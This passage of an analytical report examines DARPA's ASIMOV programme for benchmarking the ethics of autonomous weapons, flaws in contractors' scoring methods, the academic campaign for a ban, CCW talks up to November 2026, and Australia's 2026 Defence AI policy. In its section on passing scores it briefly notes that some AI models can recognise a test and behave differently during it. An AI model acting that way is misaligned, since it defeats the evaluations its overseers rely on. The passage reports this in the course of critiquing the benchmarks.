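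DARPA wants to measure how a weapon reasons about ethically difficult attacks separately from how well it detects and classifies objects. That helps engineers find the cause of a failure. But a weapon that reasons perfectly can still harm civilians it fails to detect, so a commander needs both results.

DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants an operation to achieve, "a key facet" of ASIMOV. The call lists it among the things a benchmark might observe, alongside the rules of engagement, no-strike lists, estimates of civilian harm and whether the weapon had an alternative. These can conflict. If the commander wants the radar destroyed within ten minutes and the family has not left, a drone can follow the intent or protect the family. The call confines the work to standards that include international humanitarian law, so a benchmark should not let close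 obedience make up for an unlawful attack, as a simple average of the two scores would.

DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. By the end of the second phase, a benchmark should be able to assess 95% of the scenarios it is meant for and return the correct level in 95% of trials. The second target can be checked only if somebody already knows the correct level. The call's example instead measures how often similar scenarios get the same score, which is easier to check but less useful, because a benchmark that gave every weapon a 5 would pass. Similar scenarios should also sometimes get different scores, for example when a soldier in the corner of one image is raising his hands.

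In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contract holders: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

### The UNSW Canberra project

UNSW's contract is for "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", a project led by Deane-Peter Baker. The partners at Arizona State University include psychologists, engineers, computer scientists and life scientists (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*). UNSW is contributing computing researchers from Canberra and lawyers from Sydney. Baker told UNSW that international discussion of autonomous weapons had stayed "at a level of generality", and that the project would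 instead evaluate particular systems.

Testing systems for readiness is a change from most of Baker's earlier work, which asks whether autonomous weapons as a class are acceptable. A readiness test could approve one drone and reject another. The title suggests that software will generate scenarios designed to make a weapon fail, but the universities' announcements do not explain the method, and no published results from 2025 or 2026 that name the project have been found. One possible reason is that, under the funding call, contractors were expected to need DARPA's permission to publish, although DARPA said in December 2024 that the work would be public.

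The closest published research from UNSW Canberra is *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025). The US defence department partly funded the work through a subcontract to UNSW, but the paper does not mention ASIMOV, so the work may be separate. The paper is about how software should combine several ethical measures when a simulation has too many decisions for people to judge each one. People would choose the measures beforehand and make the final choice afterwards.

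Akay and colleagues weight each measure based on how much it varies across simulated situations. In their made-up example, an autonomous weapon could operate in either of two scenarios, and they score each scenario for force protection (the military advantage of attacking) and proportionality.

| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |

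Scenario 1 ranks first if force protection receives more than about 46% of the weight, as it does under two of the three methods (54% and 50%). The third method gives it only 7%, and scenario 2 ranks first by a wide margin.

That third method is the only one that uses an expert's opinion. The expert predicts how each measure's variation will divide between the scenarios, and a measure gets more weight the further the simulation results are from that prediction. Proportionality gets 93% of the weight because the expert was less accurate about it. If the prediction for proportionality had been exactly right, its weight would have been zero. The weights therefore depend on the size of the expert's errors, which has little to do with moral importance.

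Weighting by variation has another problem. Akay and colleagues reason that casualties should count for less in the decision if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for choosing between options, since a harm common to all of them gives no reason to prefer one, but it would be a very poor way to decide whether to use the weapon at all. They also assume that someone has already found acceptable measures for things like proportionality, so even a perfect weighting method would solve only the later part of the problem.

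### A drone that ignored bystanders

Other contractors have published more. Kitware (2024), a US software company, announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that several Kitware researchers helped develop. The paper credits DARPA's funding without naming the programme, but the benchmark uses ASIMOV's vocabulary and the same five principles. It breaks these principles down into 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle.

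The test used a simulated drone that searched for military equipment such as a mobile radar. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the scenarios rated as easier. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

This seems to be the programme's most useful result so far, because a test of mission success alone would have missed the danger. It was also fairly easy to find, since the drone's published conditions for engaging a target cover how confident and consistent its identification is but do not mention bystanders. Even if the drone had passed all 215 simulated configurations in the trials, and these had been independent, testers could only have ruled out failure rates above about 1.4%.

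The scoring is harder to defend. Each scenario gets a difficulty rating from 0 to 100, which is the lowest of its ratings for factors such as rain, fog, altitude and time of day. This stops a system from getting too much credit for passing, but it also means that an extremely hard scene can get a "low" rating. A flight at 6,000 metres in the thickest fog, eight hours from midday, would rate only 10 if it was not raining.

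A system can also raise its score by failing part of a test. In an example from the paper, a test has three parts with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and the score is the lowest difficulty that the system passes. A system that passes all three parts scores 30, but one that fails only the easiest part scores 50. The benchmark also reports the share of parts passed, which falls from 100% to 67%, so a careful reader would notice the failure, but a buyer who compared only the headline scores would choose the worse system.

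### Saab and MIT's search for revealing tests

Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) focus more on which tests to run. Their framework, RESPECT, uses language models to help simulate ethically difficult scenarios, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Saab and MIT Partner with DARPA on ASIMOV Programme*. In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a related method, also funded by DARPA. Two of them lead the Saab–MIT contract.

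The method works in a loop:

1. A simulator runs two scenarios and records measurable outcomes, such as damage from a fire and from the chemicals used to fight it.
2. A judge looks at both sets of outcomes and picks one.
3. One statistical model learns how scenarios lead to outcomes, and another learns which outcomes the judge prefers.
4. The software picks the next pair of scenarios, favouring those that would teach the models most or that fit the judge's criteria best.

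Parashar and colleagues report that their method found up to twice as many of the best test cases as competing methods did, which is an advantage if each test is expensive. However, testers could not add the results to the table of clean trials above, because the software chooses scenarios deliberately rather than at random. A search of this kind is good at finding failures but cannot show how often they would occur in use. If the UNSW project is adversarial in the sense its title suggests, it will have the same limitation.

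The published experiments were about power grids, firefighting drones and traffic routes, and none involved a weapon. They mainly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, as the judge and told it what a stakeholder would want. Parashar and colleagues found the results fairly stable when they changed the model or the wording, but acknowledge that models standing in for people need continuing checks against human values. The method also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed and that the designers already know every outcome worth measuring, and both assumptions are often false in war.

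### Whose values set the score

In the power grid experiment, the software favoured quite different grids depending on whether the simulated stakeholder judging them cared mainly about serving neglected areas or about low cost. Parashar and colleagues explicitly take no position on whose criteria are right.

The US military sets most of the values in ASIMOV through its doctrine, its rules and the commander's intent. DARPA has a group on ethical, legal and social issues to bring in other views, but under the funding call the group can only advise and has no veto. A Yemeni doctor and an American colonel might agree that a drone should not bomb a hospital and still disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable in destroying a radar. A score based on the colonel's answer would measure compliance with US policy. That may be what the US military needs, but Australia should not adopt the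 score without checking that its own law and policy would lead to the same answer.

Contractors also have an interest in the outcome. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of AI weapons sounded like a satirical headline. When asked whether military contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said "they do anyway." A public benchmark could improve on that, provided people outside the companies can inspect and run it.

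Asaro's deeper objection is that ethics is not quantitative, because people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them over a lifetime. This is a good reason not to call a high-scoring drone virtuous, but a weaker reason not to count how often it marks a target next to a child, since testers can do that whether or not the drone has a character. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the programme as a way to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. Her argument is reasonable if DARPA is willing to publish a negative result.

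### Whether ethical difficulty fits on one scale

The factors in the vehicle-detection example from *REBAR* all make a vehicle harder to see, as fog does, so "ethical difficulty" there largely means difficulty in seeing. Decisions can also be hard for other reasons. A wounded soldier who reaches for something is easy to see but hard to judge, and a commander who must weigh destroying a radar against harming a family may know every fact and still find the decision difficult. A drone could progress from tests in light fog to tests in heavy fog without becoming any better at recognising surrender.

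CoVar, another contractor, has a more ambitious plan. In RoboticsTomorrow's *Duality AI Partners with CoVar on DARPA Program to Define Ethical Standards* (2025), its technology chief promised "a new mathematics of ethics" that would use knowledge graphs to represent both the scenario and the commander's intent. Such a graph could record that a family is beside the radar and that the commander wants the radar destroyed, but it would not by itself determine how to weigh the family's safety against destroying the radar.

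Scoring each criterion separately is safer than combining the scores into a total. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes five qualitative criteria for military AI: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Qualitative ratings are harder to compare, but they also make it harder to hide a serious weakness behind several strengths. Some results should be minimum requirements for a weapon. For example, a system that attacks people who have surrendered should fail, however traceable its decisions are.

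### Whether a passing score should permit use

A passing score is useful evidence for a legal review but should not replace it, because the reviewer must still decide which uses are lawful. A benchmark also cannot settle Sparrow's argument from respect, because he objects even to accurate machines.

Companies will also become familiar with the test, because DARPA intends to make the tools available to everyone. Public access lets outsiders find flaws like the one in *REBAR*'s scoring, but it also lets a developer adjust a weapon until it passes without making it safer in other situations. Some newer AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Defence could make it harder to tune weapons to the test by keeping a set of scenarios secret and changing them regularly.

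Failing scores are easier to act on than passing ones. If a drone repeatedly marks targets beside bystanders in simple simulated scenes, it is unsafe near civilians, unless the simulator is at fault. An army can keep that drone out of towns without 3,000 trials or agreement on the nature of ethics.

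## The academic campaign for a ban

Since 2009, Australian academics have helped to lead the campaign for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but successive Australian governments have declined to support one. The campaigners want states to bind one another by treaty because an army can drop its own rules, such as keeping an unsafe drone out of towns, if a war goes badly.

### Open letters and a boycott

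In 2009, Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. They asked states to start discussing arms control for military robots, including bans on armed autonomous systems and on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. In 2012, ICRAC helped to found a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Larger organisations such as Human Rights Watch did much of the lobbying that followed ICRAC's early work.

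In July 2015, Toby Walsh helped to organise an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had already signed it, and thousands more signed later. They wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would probably not have covered the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. At the end of 2016, the CCW states replaced their informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts. The letter may have encouraged them, but they were already discussing the subject before the letter.

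Walsh released a second letter in August 2017, when the same conference met in Melbourne. This time the signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. They asked the CCW states to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but did not specifically ask for a ban. The new expert group was due to meet for the first time that week, but the meeting was postponed to November because some states had not paid their contributions.

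Shortly before the November meeting, 122 AI researchers working in Australia wrote to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull. According to Computerworld, they wanted Australia to "take a firm global stand" against weapons that remove meaningful human control. Australia did not take that stand. The Australian broadcaster SBS later reported that in March 2018 the foreign minister, Julie Bishop, had called it "premature" to consider a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

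A month after Bishop's remark, Walsh turned to a boycott. The Korean university KAIST had opened an AI research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The president gave that assurance within days, and the researchers called off the boycott.

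The boycott got the quickest response of all these actions, probably because a university depends on the goodwill of other researchers much more than a government does. Whether it stopped anything is less clear, because KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons, and its promise left it free to do other military research with Hanwha. The following year, UNSW could have given much the same assurance about its own programme, since Galliott insisted that a human would still make the final decision.

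### Walsh's practical case

Sparrow's arguments concern what a state owes the people it kills. Walsh is more worried about what will happen when autonomous weapons are cheap and widespread. The 2015 letter compares these weapons with Kalashnikov rifles. It argues that, unlike nuclear weapons, they require no rare materials, so any significant military power could mass-produce them, and that they would eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.

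Walsh told Computerworld that someone could order such weapons to kill all the children in a place, or everyone of a particular race, and the weapons would obey. Better software does not answer this objection. The case for accurate machines depends on their users wanting to obey the law, but a militia planning a massacre could use accurate recognition to find its victims.

Human control also limits how much killing a small group can do, even if the operators are not very good at catching errors. In the earlier example of vehicles that ask a person to approve each decision, one operator could reasonably manage about four. At that rate, an attack with 1,000 drones would need 250 trained operators, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. Without the approvals, a few people could launch all 1,000.

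Walsh and his co-signatories also argued that replacing soldiers with machines makes it easier for governments to start wars, because fewer of their own people will die. This is plausible, but cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones have the same effect, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave governments with both. The argument about proliferation seems stronger, because that danger depends more directly on removing the operator.

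### Whether a ban could be verified

The features that make these weapons easy to spread also make a ban hard to enforce. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so an owner could install autonomous targeting within hours of a drone passing inspection.

Walsh often replies by pointing to earlier treaties. In 1995 the CCW states banned blinding laser weapons without inspections, and no army appears to have used them on a large scale since. The Biological Weapons Convention, which also has no inspection system, is a less encouraging precedent because the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of it.

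The problem is more serious for some aims of a ban than for others. A ban without inspections would offer little protection against a major power that kept its software secret. It should work better against the open arms market, because a company would struggle to sell thousands of autonomous weapons without telling customers what they do. Investigators could also examine weapons recovered after an attack. The hardest case is a militia that installs freely available recognition software on a commercial drone, because the militia needs no arms company and would ignore the treaty. A ban could therefore slow the spread of purpose-built weapons more than the spread of improvised ones, and would only partly prevent what Walsh fears.

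Some governments also say that they cannot negotiate until everyone agrees on a definition. The Future of Life Institute (2024) answers that states began negotiating the ban on cluster munitions before defining them, and left the definition until the end. The objection is now much weaker because the CCW's expert group agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026.

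### Whether a ban would bind only the scrupulous

Singapore made another common objection at a preparatory meeting that month. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but said it would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons did not join. Law-abiding countries would then give up a weapon that their enemies kept.

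Australia does not apply this reasoning to every weapon. It belongs to the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. In a working paper for the CCW, Australia (2025) reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to ending the harm that mines cause. Supporters of the treaty argue, with some justification, that it made mines disreputable and reduced the trade in them even among countries outside it. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. This suggests that a ban can last for decades without the major powers but still fail in countries that border a threatening one.

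The capabilities Australia would give up also depend on what a treaty prohibits. SafeGround's *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020) called for a ban on developing, producing and using any fully autonomous weapon. Campaigners now mostly propose two sets of rules, which the Future of Life Institute describes as a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and limits on when and where states could use other autonomous weapons. Under such a treaty, Australia could probably keep an underwater drone that hunts warships within a set area and time, but not a drone that hunts infantry. A country with a long coastline and a small navy could accept this treaty much more easily, and it would be easier to defend against the charge that it would disarm only the countries that obey it.

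### Why Galliott left

Galliott, who turned against the campaign in 2015, had been a vocal supporter of ICRAC and had signed an open letter. Computerworld does not identify the letter, but if it was Walsh's, Galliott changed his mind within about five months. He later said he regretted contributing to "fearmongering".

He predicted that states would never agree to a ban, and for over a decade they have not. But they have now agreed to draft an instrument of some kind, which seems to be more than he expected.

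Galliott's other reason, that he could do more good by working with developers, explains well how he chose to spend his own time, but it is weaker as a criticism of the campaign, because some academics can work with engineers while others press for a treaty. Rain Liivoja, who led the programme with him, has argued that legal reviews and a treaty are compatible. Law and the Future of War, a Queensland research group, went further in evidence to the Parliament of Australia, suggesting that Defence and its allies could be more proactive about regulating autonomous weapons. Researchers could evidently accept Defence's money without sharing Galliott's pessimism about new rules.

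Galliott also dismissed the backlash against his project as coming from a small group of "absolute pacifist peaceniks". That may describe some of the project's critics, but it poorly describes opponents of autonomous weapons in general. Walsh's first letter asked only for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, and many of its signatories built AI for a living.

### Public opinion and the Australian campaign

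In an Ipsos poll from December 2018, which Computerworld cites, 59% of Australians opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 15% supported it.

Ipsos did the survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the result measures a first reaction to an unfamiliar subject. In the American study that Galliott and Wyatt cited, more favourable wording reduced opposition by 21 percentage points. A similar fall in Australia would reduce opposition to 38%. The poll also predates years of drone warfare in Ukraine, which could have hardened opposition or made the weapons seem normal. A new Australian poll that tested both kinds of wording would be better evidence of what the public thinks than either side's confidence.

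The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has grown from about 160 organisations in 2020 to more than 240. SafeGround lists itself, Digital Rights Watch, the Medical Association for Prevention of War, Pax Christi and two Quaker groups among the Australian members. Matilda Byrne coordinates the Australian campaign from SafeGround. Much of the campaign's work is explaining to Australians what their government says at the Geneva talks, which few journalists follow, and arguing for a different position. SafeGround was already calling for an urgent review of Australia's position before the CCW's previous review conference (McNabb, 2021, *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*).

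Byrne's main complaint is that the government's policy does not match its words. In September 2025 the foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the UN Security Council that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines" and that countries must set the rules together. Yet Byrne writes in *Red Lines & AI Warfare* that Australia remained among the few countries that rejected the need for a new treaty, along with Britain and the United States, its partners in the AUKUS security agreement.

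Wong's statement and the policy do not strictly contradict each other. Rules need not take the form of a treaty, and "decision" can be read in more than one way. Under Australia's system of control, the government could say that an officer makes the decision about life and death by launching a drone into a search area, even though the drone then picks the target. Byrne would say that the machine made the decision. Wong's sentence therefore sounds like a commitment to the campaign's position but does not rule out the weapons the campaign wants to prohibit. The government could remove the ambiguity by saying whether a person must choose each human target.

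Byrne is also concerned about how quickly Australian industry is moving. She reports that an American company has bought Athena AI, whose software warns operators about civilians and protected symbols, and that the software's makers now advertise it as part of an armed ground vehicle called the Warfighter. This shows that a company can combine software designed to prevent unlawful attacks with a weapon that the software's first designers may not have had in mind, although it does not show that the vehicle attacks people by itself. Australia has no specific law on how much autonomy such a combination may have.

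Her proposal for AUKUS is more constructive. She argues that a treaty would give the three partners common requirements, so they would not have to run joint projects under different interpretations of the law. Common standards would help when Australian and American drones operate together. But the partners could agree on them without a treaty, and the United States opposes binding rules, so this argument alone is unlikely to persuade the Australian government.

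### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW states hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners had treated the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 as their best opportunity yet. They had a text to work from, a set of "elements of an instrument" that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September after three years of work. The text covers how to describe the weapons, the need for control and human judgement, ways of reducing risk, and accountability.

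States had cut a lot from the text to reach that consensus. At the preparatory meeting, Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted the loss of passages on making the weapons reliable, predictable and traceable. Ireland also regretted that the text no longer called for a legal review after a system is modified, a problem Australian lawyers have worked on for years. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

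Before the conference, campaigners asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol to the convention that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, which relied partly on Reuters. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the plan.

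The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028, it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The instrument could become a binding protocol, a political declaration or something in between.

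Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity, Anews reported. Both descriptions seem fair. Several countries had warned that the conference might just renew the old mandate, under which the experts had to produce only elements of an instrument. The experts now have to produce the instrument itself. But the states that refused a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028, and by then more armies will have built autonomous weapons into their plans.

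### Australia's position and votes

Consensus decisions leave no record of individual votes, and the Australian government does not seem to have published a statement from the conference. It did not co-sponsor the proposal to start negotiations, and press reports do not name it among the opponents. Its position is easier to judge from what it did in the years before.

At the UN General Assembly, Australia has generally avoided opposing resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2023, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first such resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Australia does not appear among the opponents or abstainers in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, so it almost certainly voted in favour. The resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so voting for it did not mean supporting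 a ban. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that Australia told the Assembly in the same year that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding treaty.

The resolution of October 2026 was a harder test because it called for negotiations. It received 163 votes. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, so Australia did not join the United States in voting against it. Australia may have been among the remaining 25 of the UN's 193 members, which abstained or did not vote.

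The clearest evidence of Australia's diplomatic position is a joint statement it delivered on behalf of 21 countries in May 2025, at informal UN consultations in New York. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records their view that a process outside the CCW's expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". This could be read as a preference about where to negotiate, or as a way of keeping the subject in a forum where any country can block a treaty.

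The 21 countries' next steps help to distinguish the two. In September 2025, 39 CCW states and three observers said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists nine of the countries that had joined Australia in May, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. Those nine evidently supported the CCW and also wanted it to produce a result. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea did not sign.

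Australia's alliance with the United States probably influences its position, but does not fully explain it. The signatories included more than a dozen NATO members and New Zealand, which shares intelligence with Australia and the United States and later co-sponsored the 2026 proposal. AUKUS gives Australia closer ties to American weapons programmes than New Zealand has, and Australia is spending far more on its own autonomous weapons and aircraft. Both are reasons for a government to avoid committing itself.

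Australia's position may have changed since. By September 2026, the group led by Brazil had grown to 47 countries, but it is unclear whether Australia was one of them. In its working paper of November 2025, Australia criticised "obstructionist tactics" in the CCW and promised to do its utmost for a successful outcome, but did not say whether that outcome should be binding. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warns that public debate can make states seem simply for or against a treaty when their positions are more nuanced. That seems true of Australia, which supported international work on the rules but had not publicly committed to making them binding.

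The new mandate lets it postpone that choice until 2028. If the experts fail to agree then, supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Australia would then have to decide whether it had objected in 2025 to the forum or to the treaty. Stop Killer Robots had identified the General Assembly route before the conference.

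## What Defence adopted and what its funding does to the research

Australia has put off deciding whether it wants a binding treaty, but it has written rules for its own forces in the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). Defence released the policy in March 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026). The eleven-page document covers all AI in Defence, from office software to weapons, at every stage from research to disposal.

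### Three obligations and an accountable officer

The policy places three obligations on Defence.

- Lawfulness: its use of AI must comply with Australian and international law, including international humanitarian law and human rights law.
- Values-based principles: an identifiable official must answer for every outcome, and Defence must consider how each system affects people. Systems must be explainable, reliable and secure, and their design must let people detect and correct unintended bias and harm.
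- Proportionate controls: the amount of testing, training and oversight depends on the likely and possible consequences of using the system.

At each stage of its life, a system has an Accountable Officer who answers for it. For the radar-hunting drone in the earlier examples, this might be a design authority during development and a capability manager once the drone enters service. At each handover, the outgoing officer must document the drone's risks and limits and explain them to the successor. Officers can delegate tasks but remain accountable.

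Documented handovers would help in the case where an engineer knew that the drone could not detect people but the officer who launched it did not. But the policy requires these handovers only between Accountable Officers, and the examples it gives are people who design, sponsor or manage equipment. It requires training for users but does not expressly require anyone to give the launching officer the list of known weaknesses. Defence could fix this by attaching the list to the authority to launch.

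The policy also states that humans will always be accountable for what AI does. This settles who must answer to Defence, but not whether it is fair to blame that person, which was Sparrow's question. The policy still improves on "blank check" responsibility, because the officer accepts documented risks.

Personnel must seek legal advice on weapons as early as possible, starting when Defence first studies the technology. The advice determines whether a weapon needs an Article 36 review, and at which stages. This duty applies to AI "in a weapon system", so it is unclear whether it covers software such as Athena AI, which only advises the person who fires.

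A "control model" describes how people and an AI system interact, how people keep control of it, and how it interacts with other machines. The examples range from direct human oversight, through human-machine teaming, to machine-machine teaming. The Accountable Officer must make sure the model is appropriate, but the policy sets no minimum level of human involvement. These rules would allow a munition that chooses which trucks to attack if it passed legal review and the officer considered the controls adequate.

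### How far the policy follows the research

Much of this would be familiar to the Australian researchers. The 2019 ethics method also called for a particular person to be accountable for each risk, and the policy lists "trusted autonomy" among the things AI could make possible. The policy most closely resembles Australia's 2019 system of control. Both rely on layers of rules, training and testing throughout a system's life, including an evaluation after it has been used. But the system of control was itself set out in a government paper, so this resemblance mostly shows that Defence has been consistent.

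The policy omits some of the main ideas in the research. It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", possibly because campaigners use it to describe what a treaty should require. It discusses bias in AI systems but does not mention automation bias, which affects the people who rely on them. Its introduction discusses trust only as public trust in Defence's use of AI, whereas the experiments on advice from machines suggest that users can trust a system too much. Training could address that, but the policy does not specify what the training should teach.

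Defence's 2026 policy does not list the 2019 ethics method among its related documents. The documents it lists include the government's AI ethics principles, an ethics framework from the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence agency), and international statements on military AI. In evidence to the Parliament of Australia in 2024, Defence named similar sources for the policy, which it was still developing, along with British and American policies. The policy most likely came from these sources. The researchers may have influenced it through meetings or colleagues in Defence, but their ideas about accountability and risk are too common for similar ideas in the policy to prove this.

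Drafts, consultation records or the adoption of a distinctive idea could show that research influenced Defence's rules. The clearest example is a change to a legal procedure, in which the Defence Force added Copeland's functional review to its guide to weapons reviews. As a senior Defence Force lawyer, he was unusually well placed to bring this about.

### What academics told Parliament

A parliamentary committee reviews Defence's annual reports, and two of its inquiries considered autonomous systems. The inquiry into the 2022–23 report heard from several of the Queensland lawyers. Their research group, Law and the Future of War, told the inquiry that Defence's policy on AI had been "confused and convoluted". The group wanted Defence to be clearer about who was responsible for the policy and to consult the public more.

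Rain Liivoja was more positive about the law itself. He told the committee in March 2024 that international humanitarian law can in principle deal with new technologies, although lawyers may have to reinterpret some rules. He accepted that a court might find no individual with the intent needed for a war crime conviction, but said the state that chose to use the system would then be responsible.

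The Australian Human Rights Commission disagreed. It said that AI arguably cannot apply the proportionality rule, however much the technology improves, because it cannot understand the value of human life. It wanted a ban on lethal military technology that works without an informed human in the loop. Its argument about proportionality is weaker when an officer makes this judgement before launching the weapon, though the officer then has to predict what the weapon will find.

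Lauren Sanders gave evidence that if several AI tools contribute to choosing a target, each needs independent assurance that it meets the required standard. Combining tools can also create problems that testing each tool separately does not reveal. If a process requires three tools to all be right, and each is right 95% of the time with independent errors, the process succeeds only 86% of the time.

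The committee largely agreed with Liivoja. It concluded that existing law, particularly Article 36, can regulate AI in weapons, and that state responsibility will apply if no individual is responsible. This is a reasonable answer to the legal difficulty, because a victim's government could still demand reparations from Australia, but it does not meet Sparrow's demand that a person accept responsibility for each decision to kill. The committee also did not explain how it would address the Commission's complaint that Article 36 reviews are secret and unenforceable.

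Its report came out in November 2024. The recommendations, summarised by the Parliament of Australia (2024), included that Defence:

- establish frameworks for testing and evaluating systems before deployment
- address problems such as automation bias
- train personnel to understand the technology's limits
- keep meeting its Article 36 obligations.

These recommendations follow the research on trust more closely than the 2026 policy does. The policy includes testing and training in its controls but doesn't mention automation bias, even though the committee had raised it.

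The next inquiry, described in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, was more concerned with how quickly Australia could acquire drones. Its main academic witness on the subject was Oleksandra Molloy, a senior lecturer in aviation at UNSW, who wanted Defence to buy more cheap uncrewed systems and help industry produce them more quickly. She pointed out that a $500 drone can hit a $20 million tank. Even if only one drone in a hundred succeeded, each tank hit would cost $50,000 in drones. The economic argument is strong, but using drones in large numbers increases the need for rules that work at speed, because nobody can supervise thousands of them individually.

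Security & Defence PLuS, a partnership of universities in the three AUKUS countries, asked for continued investment in research on trustworthy AI. Its argument may well be right, but universities would receive some of that money.

The committee wrote that it had received "limited evidence" about how Defence complies with its international obligations, but was satisfied that Defence does comply. Its published reasoning does little to justify that confidence. It also acknowledged that it did not know everything Defence planned to buy.

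The Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2023–24* (2026) makes three recommendations about autonomous systems: that the government consider the role of small, cheap ones, explain how it will help industry increase production, and ensure that the regulations on their use are "fit for purpose" and have due regard for international humanitarian law. The last has little practical force, because the government could claim to have met it without changing anything. A requirement to publish how many AI weapons had gone through legal review would have been easier to check.

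### How the government answered

The government seems to have been slow to respond to the November 2024 report. Responses are due within three months, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports*, but the Parliament's *Government Response* page for that inquiry was still empty in August 2025. The *Government Response* page for the later inquiry was also empty in January 2026, but that report had come out only that month. It is unclear whether the government has answered either report since.

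Such delays are common. In February 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, counted 78 committee reports since 2022, 57 of them without any response (*Question to the Prime Minister*, 2026). The government did answer the committee's inquiry into the 2021–22 Defence report, but its response is dated January 2025, about 19 months after the inquiry's last hearing (Parliament of Australia, *Government Response*, 2025). The missing responses are therefore weak evidence that the government is avoiding autonomous weapons in particular.

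Defence probably wrote the 2026 policy before the committee's second report, so the policy is unlikely to be even an indirect answer to it. The policy came out two months after the report but refers to the inquiry as if it were still under way. It also lists the committee first among the external bodies that oversee Defence. But a committee that receives limited evidence and waits a long time for answers cannot do much of the detailed checking that military AI needs.

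### Criticism of the policy

Within a week of the policy's release, Zena Assaad and SIPRI researcher Netta Goussac criticised it for lacking an implementation plan. In *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026), they write that it draws on the policies of Australia's closest allies but reads more like "a statement of intent".

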